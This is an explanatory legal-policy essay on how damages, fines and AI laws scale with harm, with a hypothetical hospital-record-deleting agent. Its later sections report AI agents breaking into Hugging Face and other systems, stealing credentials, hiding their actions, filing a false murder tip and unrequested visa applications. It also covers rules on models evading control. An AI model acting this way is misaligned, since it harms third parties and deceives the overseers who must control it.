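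The case closest to an industrial disaster is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008). In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. The captain, who had relapsed into heavy drinking, had left the bridge two minutes before a difficult turn. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon, which an appeals court cut to $2.5 billion and the Supreme Court cut to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensation. The justices were interpreting maritime law, not the Constitution, and mainly wanted penalties to be predictable. Studies suggested that punitive damages were typically about 0.65 times compensation. The justices therefore thought one to one was a fair upper limit when the conduct was reckless but neither malicious nor done mainly for profit, and when the defendant had no realistic chance of escaping detection.

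Here is what the various ratios would allow on the hospital's $50 million, assuming that the hospital can recover all of it:

| Punitive damages to compensation | Source of the ratio | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1 | Struck down in the BMW case | $25 billion | $25.05 billion |
| 145 to 1 | Struck down in the State Farm case | $7.25 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 9 to 1 | The highest single-digit ratio | $450 million | $500 million |
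| 3 to 1 | The most common ratio among state caps in 2008 | $150 million | $200 million |
| 1 to 1 | The maritime limit from the Exxon case | $50 million | $100 million |

The hospital's claim would come under state law, so the maritime limit wouldn't bind the court. But because $50 million is a substantial sum, a judge who followed the State Farm ruling might still stop at or near a one-to-one ratio. The danger to patients would be an argument for a higher ratio, since the Campbells' loss was only emotional and financial.

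Under these rulings, the permitted multiple tends to shrink as the loss grows. Someone who loses $4,000 through outrageous conduct may get nine times that or more in punitive damages, but a hospital that loses $50 million may get only another $50 million. Punitive damages can therefore rise more slowly than harm. In the Exxon case, they were also a fairly small part of the company's total costs. Exxon had already spent about $2.1 billion on cleanup and had agreed to pay at least $1.3 billion more in fines, restitution and settlements.

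### Fines under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, limits fines by the size of the company. Article 99 has three ceilings:

- for practices that the Act bans outright, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover;
- for most other breaches, €15 million or 3%;
- for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, €7.5 million or 1%.

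The higher figure applies in each case, except that the lower one applies to small companies. For developers of general-purpose models, the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101* separately allows fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches.

If the developer of the hospital agent has a turnover of €2 billion, the Commission can fine it up to €60 million for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum is the same whether the agent closes one hospital or a hundred. A rival with a turnover of €200 million that committed the same breach and caused the same harm could be fined at most €15 million.

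Severity does affect the size of a fine below the ceiling. Article 99 requires national authorities to consider the gravity of the breach and its consequences, including the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. They must also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, whether it reported the breach itself, and what it did to limit the damage. Article 101 requires the European Commission to consider the "nature, gravity and duration of the infringement", but doesn't mention victims or damage. The Commission could reasonably treat a breach as graver because it led to deaths, but it could also decide that gravity depends on how far the company departed from the rules.

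The maximum fine depends on which rule a company broke. A large company that uses a banned system to give citizens a "social score" can be fined 7% of its annual turnover even if nobody has lost anything yet, while a company whose negligent breach of an ordinary safety duty contributes to several deaths faces at most 3%. For some systems, the Commission's AI Office can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. That is about €274,000 a day for the €2 billion company, which gives it a reason to stop the breach quickly, but not necessarily to stop the most harmful breach first.

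California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets a much lower maximum penalty. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. If the agent's developer had promised in its framework to run the skipped test, it could owe up to $1 million for breaking that promise, whether or not a hospital closed. That is 0.05% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion.

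A fine charged for a risky act, whether or not harm results, can be much smaller than the potential harm and still match the expected harm. If regulators catch every violation, California's maximum of $1 million per violation matches a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $1 billion disaster. But a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $100 million, a hundred times that maximum. The European ceiling of €60 million would also be too low, though by much less.

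### How a death changes the crime

Criminal law often punishes causing a death much more severely than risking one. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly puts somebody in danger of death commits a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison. If the victim dies, the same recklessness is manslaughter, with a maximum of ten years. Luck therefore affects the punishment for recklessly risking a death, although the Code punishes some failed attempts as severely as successful ones.

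English law makes a similar distinction for companies. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company commits an offence if a gross failure in how it manages its activities causes a death and its senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. If a patient died in a diverted ambulance, prosecutors would have to examine how managers had organised testing in general, as well as the conduct of the engineer who skipped the test. If the technician stopped the agent before anyone died, the company would not have committed this offence, however bad its management had been.

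English health and safety law gives much less weight to luck. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the offence is exposing people to risk, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anybody was hurt. The Sentencing Council's guideline for judges in England and Wales follows the same idea. The judge first assesses how blameworthy the company was, then how serious the risked harm was and how likely it was to happen. The judge then asks whether the offence exposed many people to the risk and whether it was a significant cause of actual harm. If either is true, the judge considers moving the case up one harm category or substantially up the range within its current category.

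Suppose an English court convicts both the lucky and the unlucky company under the 1974 Act. Each has a turnover above £50 million, and each skipped a test that the rest of the industry runs, which suggests high culpability. Both risked causing a death, but the likelihood was low. Under the guideline's original 2016 figures, the starting point for both is a fine of £540,000. If a patient died because of the unlucky company's agent, the judge could move that case up a category, roughly doubling the starting point to £1.1 million. The unlucky company might also owe millions in compensation, while the lucky one would owe none.

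The guideline bases the penalty mainly on the risk and adjusts it for the result. This is the closest current law comes to the compromise that the moral luck debate points towards. But it depends on whether judges can sort risks into high, medium and low likelihood. That is easier for unguarded saws, which have a long accident record, than for a new AI model.

### Hacking laws and agents that act by themselves

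Penalties under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, rise steeply with harm. A first offender who intentionally damages someone else's computer can get up to ten years in prison if the losses reach $5,000 within a year, or if the damage threatens public health or safety. The maximum rises to life in prison if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

None of this applies unless a person has the required intent. For the other main damage offences, prosecutors must prove that the hacker meant to access the computer without permission, but not always that he meant to cause damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that crippled thousands of machines. He said he hadn't meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because an earlier version of the Act, which applied to his case, required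 intent only for the unauthorised access.

In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers testing a model's abilities ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. The worm might do far more damage than Morris's did, but the researchers never intended it to enter anybody else's computer. The same problem arises when a user asks an agent only to make money and it breaks into bank accounts. Prosecutors can't charge the agent, because it isn't a legal person, and a company's criminal intent normally has to come from the people who work for it. Prosecutors would have a better case if an engineer saw what the agent was doing and deliberately let it continue. If everybody involved was only careless, prosecutors would probably have no case under this Act, however many accounts the agent emptied.

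Victims of hacking can also sue under the Act, but Congress excluded claims for the negligent design of software. The account holders would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability, and a court might class their missing money as pure economic loss.

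## AI laws that apply only above a set number of deaths or dollars

Several recent AI laws and bills contain a severity threshold, which is a number of deaths, injuries or dollars at which a rule starts or stops applying. Damages and fines, by contrast, usually rise gradually with harm, if they rise at all. A threshold can determine which harms a developer must prepare for (for example, by testing its model before release), which incidents it must report, and when the government may stop a model. It can also set the level of harm above which the developer is immune from lawsuits. A higher threshold benefits developers unless it is the threshold for immunity, since they would then be immune in fewer cases.

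The main arguments for a numerical threshold are practical. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users makes mistakes every minute, and an agency would learn little from a report on each one. Ordinary law already covers small injuries, and a number is easier to apply than a word like "serious". The disadvantage is that a single victim can determine whether a rule applies. Somebody also has to count the victims or, if the rule concerns a future risk, predict their number.

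### The American laws and the EU's rules compared

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Critical harm covered mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from certain crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. The bill didn't define mass casualties. Newsom objected to the bill's other threshold, which generally limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

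SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, concentrates on disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something on a short list:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
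- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they handle these risks, but they don't have to discuss a risk of killing 20 people.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments in 2026 removed the ban and adopted California's definition. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The bill's first version, SB 3261, as filed with the Illinois General Assembly, also used California's numbers. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary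 by the law firm McDermott, describes the final bill as closely aligned with the California and New York laws. SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. The original RAISE Act also required an audit, but legislators removed the requirement after the industry objected, according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026).

| Law | Severity threshold | What depends on it | Deadline for reporting incidents |
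|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | Duty of care, ban on release, reporting | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Contents of the safety framework, some reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
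| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 in its first version | Much the same as SB 53, plus yearly audits | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in danger |
| EU AI Act | One death, or another harm on a list | Reporting | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest infrastructure failures |

Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it causes even one death, or serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. An incident is also serious if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A voluntary code of practice sets the same deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models, and adds a five-day deadline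 for serious cybersecurity breaches.

Reporting deadlines in both America and Europe are shorter in urgent cases, but the criteria differ. In California and Illinois, the deadline shortens if people are still in danger. The Illinois limit falls from 72 hours to 24 if there is a risk of serious injury or death (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*). The European deadlines depend on what harm has already happened, but they don't strictly follow its severity. A developer has ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious and irreversible infrastructure failure, perhaps because such failures can spread.

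Gomez and colleagues criticise both approaches. They think a developer can't readily test whether an incident caused "serious harm to a person's health" or breached fundamental rights, because nobody has defined those phrases in measurable terms. California's numbers are clear, but they leave out moderate harm, such as a breach affecting 10,000 users that causes documented psychological injury. They point to the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms as an intermediate model. Those rules use several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

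California's law, SB 53, may still change. OpenAI had opposed it, but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Immunity for the largest harms: Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability for the worst harms. It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. New York's original RAISE Act used a closely similar definition to identify harms that developers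 must prevent, rather than to limit victims' ability to sue.

To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol and a report summarising its test results, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. It could skip these steps if it didn't reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

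Suppose an agent deletes the records of one hospital after another, each deletion costs $50 million, and the losses count as damage to property rights. After 19 hospitals, the developer can be liable for all $950 million. The twentieth deletion brings the total to $1 billion, and a developer that meets the conditions then owes nothing to any of the 20 hospitals. This reverses marginal deterrence, because after the nineteenth deletion the developer would save $950 million if the agent deleted one more hospital's records. If the developer deliberately let the agent continue, a court would probably call that reckless and remove the protection, but responding slowly might not count as reckless.

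The bill would also have reversed the usual courtroom positions by giving each victim a reason to argue that the total harm was small and the developer a reason to argue that it was enormous.

Negligence alone wouldn't have cost a developer its immunity under the bill. For example, a developer that negligently skipped a test would have kept its immunity unless its own protocol had promised that test. Developers would have written these protocols, and the bill required only a high-level summary of matters such as testing procedures and safeguards. A company would therefore have been legally safer with a short protocol than with a detailed one it might fail to follow.

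According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also hoped that similar state laws would lead to a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Two law professors also objected. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that strict liability is typical for highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set a very low bar. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

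The largest AI developers could survive a $1 billion judgment, and the bill would have protected them from paying claims they could afford. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if the threshold were near the amount of damages that could ruin a company. The bill also contained no separate measure to make developers adopt the safety plans, so the immunity was their main incentive to do so.

In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the liability protection in SB 3444. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate that the company did not support the protection and had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She said some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence about the protection for an endorsement. Miller quotes her testimony and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315. SB 3444 went back to the senate's Assignments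 Committee on 22 May, and the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), lists no floor vote.

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies oversee AI developers, and that developers who met those bodies' standards get protection from some lawsuits. He suggested that the protection could apply only below a ceiling of harm, so that developers would remain liable for disasters. With a ceiling of $1 billion, the developer in the hospital example would owe nothing for the first 19 hospitals, but could owe the full $1 billion after the twentieth. Lawsuits would give it a very strong reason to stop the agent before the twentieth hospital, but little reason to stop it much earlier. If the total harm stayed below the ceiling, the hospitals would also lose their claims, even though the developer could pay these more easily than claims from a disaster.

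### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the central provision would let the government block the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

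Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Neither the department nor any other federal body could suspend the model alone. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours would begin when the evaluator finished the assessment, which might be some time after the danger appeared. Developers could pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result.

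An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and said they came from the company's Advanced AI Framework. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) argues that governments need some way to block or deter dangerous releases but should avoid giving officials overly broad powers. It suggests court approval as one possible safeguard. It also says that complying with federal rules should not give developers immunity from lawsuits under state law, the opposite of what SB 3444 would have done.

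The reported draft is narrower than the framework in at least two ways. The framework would let an agency seek remedies when an evaluation finds a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, even if the harm is not imminent. It also covers AI systems that speed up the other dangers by automating research, a category missing from the draft's reported grounds for suspension.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people, and that the draft bill leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. This somewhat overstates the case, because the draft would still require developers to test their models and report incidents, and Tech Times UK cautions that the government might keep other legal powers to respond. But the criticism of the threshold is fair, because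 California uses almost the same number mainly to decide what developers must disclose, while the draft would use it to decide whether the government could stop a model at all.

The word "imminent" could matter more than the death threshold. A model with a 1% chance of helping somebody kill a million people over the next five years has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, yet a judge might not consider the danger imminent. A model almost certain to kill 40 people this month would fall below the threshold. A test based on expected harm would cover both, but officials would have to defend uncertain probability estimates in court.

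Critics also worry about the draft's effect on state laws. Business Today reports that the draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic's framework says Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules meet or exceed the framework's strongest measures, so critics can question whether the draft meets that condition. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the House bill would also let the government halt dangerous deployments, and that leading senators have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks.

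Anthropic has an interest in who can stop a model. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration issued an export control directive that led to the suspension of two of the company's models. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this approach to controlling AI as volatile. The episode supports Anthropic's case for requiring a judge's approval, but it isn't a reason to make the judge wait for a danger to more than 50 people.

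### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent shuts down a region's emergency dispatch system and 49 people die. Under the EU's rules, one death would be enough to require a report. SB 53's casualty threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so two seriously injured survivors would bring the total to 51. A dispute about whether one survivor's injury was serious could decide whether the incident counts as a catastrophe. SB 53 also requires a report if a developer loses control of a model and even one person is injured. The company and the state might argue about whether an agent that misused permissions somebody had given it was out of control.

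Families of people killed in an AI failure could still sue under ordinary law if the harm fell below SB 53's threshold, because SB 53 doesn't grant immunity. SB 3444 would also have left the developer open to lawsuits over 49 deaths, but the families could have lost their claims if there had been 100 casualties.

Suppose the same flaw causes 1,000 separate failures over six months, each at a different clinic and each costing $2 million. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold in California's SB 53, but that law counts damage from "a single incident". Unless officials treat the series as one incident, each failure counts separately and falls far below $1 billion. SB 3444's definition of critical harm did not include the words "single incident", so a developer could have argued that the failures together amounted to critical harm and that the developer was therefore immune.

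Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping incidents that share a root cause and judging their combined severity, as the EU already requires of financial firms. In the researchers' own system, the shared cause can be a technical fault, a capability of the model or the context in which people use it, and each type of cause has its own time limit for grouping incidents. This would solve the clinic problem only if somebody could see all 1,000 failures and recognise the common flaw. If the clinics bought the agent from different suppliers, perhaps no company would have the full list of failures.

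In the third case, thieves copy a model's weights and the developer notices the theft before anyone has come to harm. SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only after it has led to harm, which the developer may be unable to see. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident generally requires harm too. Gomez and colleagues conclude that such rules lead to late detection. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, explains that by the time anyone can confirm the harm, it may have spread too far to contain.

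The researchers' evidence is mostly about how the rules are designed. They took ten incidents, asked how a set of eight criteria would classify each one, and then changed the facts to see whether the classification changed. They didn't measure how many days or weeks a confirmed-harm rule would delay reporting. But the reasoning about stolen weights is convincing without that measurement, because a developer can't report harm it can't detect.

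Researchers have proposed that an AI developer should raise the alarm before anyone confirms harm in three cases: when a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when a model's weights are stolen, and when a developer loses control of its model. In these cases there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the consequences. The World Health Organization has a similar rule for a few diseases, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. A short list will miss some incidents, though. When the researchers tested their criteria on an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin, the criteria classified it as needing no international response.

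SB 53 has one reporting trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Other texts also cover stolen model weights without requiring confirmed harm. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The EU's voluntary code sets a five-day reporting deadline for breaches that include the copying of weights. Anthropic's framework would require a report within 15 days of discovering the theft, even if no one had been hurt.

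If a model were stolen, an early report would be more useful than a power to suspend the model, because a court order against the developer wouldn't affect the thieves' copy. Once alerted, the authorities could try to trace the thieves, warn likely targets and look for signs that somebody was using the stolen model.

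## How AI failures have been punished so far, compared with the harm they did

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no AI failure disclosed by the leading developers by early November 2026 had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so none reached the thresholds described above. Smaller failures have still led to settlements, fines, a very large jury verdict and several bills in Congress, and some of the harshest responses followed failures that killed nobody.

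### Three car crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, should have been watching the road but was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, listed her inattention first among the causes, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

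Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's road tests. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did less harm and faced a harsher response. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise reported the collision to federal regulators but left out the dragging. The next day, its staff tried to show California officials a video. A law firm Cruise later hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the video and that nobody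 had mentioned the dragging.

Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal safety penalty, a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution, and $112,500 to a second California regulator, all for giving officials false or incomplete information. It reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing competition and the cost of expanding.

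The third crash led to a far larger award. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He reached down for a phone he had dropped, and the car ran through a junction into a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million, holding McGee responsible for two-thirds and Tesla for one-third.

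Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, nearly five times its share of the compensation but less than twice the total loss of $129 million. The jury valued Angulo's injuries at $70 million and the Benavides family's loss at $59 million, another case in which a defendant owed more for a survivor than for a death.

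Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to appeal to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Before the trial, Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the verdict.

### Suicides after conversations with chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed, without deciding whether the defendants were liable. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites the ruling as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems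 as products.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia, who had sued them over her son's death, and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether a Character.AI chatbot had caused her son's death. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI soon added parental controls to ChatGPT, but it denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. On 14 October 2026, eight states jointly sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

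The deaths also influenced legislators. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that senators alarmed by minors' suicides had announced a bill to ban AI companions for children and make companies criminally liable if their chatbots encourage children to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed the bill, the GUARD Act, in April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a press release from the bill's sponsor, Josh Hawley. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products, letting victims bring product liability claims. Its sponsors also cited the need to protect children in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, another release from Hawley's office.

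### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models, during an OpenAI test of their abilities. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the attack. The agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, according to a lawsuit described in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had also tried to hide what they had done.

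Dickinson Wright lists several other targets. In May an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public library of code, to temporarily stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also got into an Australian government website containing health information, reportedly tried to hack the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and scanned the United Nations' website more than 16,500 times. OpenAI apologised for the Australian break-in and said it had notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activities.

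On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents that it said had "minimal real-world impact". In one, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the police website flagged the tip as spam and no investigator received it. Another model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that the State Department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

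Nobody is known to have died or been physically injured in any of these incidents. The known harm is mostly stolen credentials, disrupted services, exposed systems, and the time people spent investigating and repairing the damage.

### How companies, regulators and courts responded

OpenAI slowed its development work in September and held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of the month because of security concerns. Anthropic restricted some of its models' internet access (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*). Delaying a flagship model can cost much more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. But the companies chose these measures themselves, and a rival with the same problem could have chosen differently.

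CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that on 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed an investigation of the whole AI industry. Infobae reports that the investigation arose from a series of incidents reported since July, and cites Reuters as calling it the first official American enforcement action over rogue agents.

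In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic filed to go public the same day and warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and force changes to its models. By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company.

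Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that companies should answer for harm done by their chatbots. He also said the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That account could make it easier to hold a company responsible, because it weakens the excuse that nobody told the agent to do anything wrong.

The Super Intelligence Force, a unit that President Trump created to oversee AI, issued a notice on the day of Anthropic's disclosures requiring AI companies to tell affected parties promptly about incidents involving their models and to repair any harm. An FTC spokesman called this "not optional". But TVN24, citing Axios, reports that the notice specified no penalty or means of enforcement. The notice warned companies about late notification, inadequate repairs and refusal to take responsibility, all of which concern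 what a company does after an incident.

The first lawsuits over the agents sought to change OpenAI's behaviour. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's hacking and unfair competition laws, asking for a court order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. The only harm it claims to have suffered is the staff time spent explaining the Hugging Face break-in to regulators and the public, so it may struggle to show it is entitled to sue. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar new models that lack independently approved safeguards. Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, brought neither suit.

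Two more states acted in November. California's attorney general sued OpenAI for allegedly developing a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over what she called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents, according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She cited no deaths, whereas Arizona prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber after its car killed someone.

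### The Senate hearing and the two liability bills

Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. He argued that an AI agent is a product, and that a company should pay if it recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most of his fellow Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that intent can be hard to prove under hacking laws and recommended strict liability for developers. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public reporting of incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

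The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's promise to make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. The bill itself treats the two groups differently, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

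- It would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- It would make a developer criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.

The legal test for developers is closer to negligence than to recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known danger. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, so it could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop developers and operators from committing or attempting hacking offences, without waiting for a large loss.

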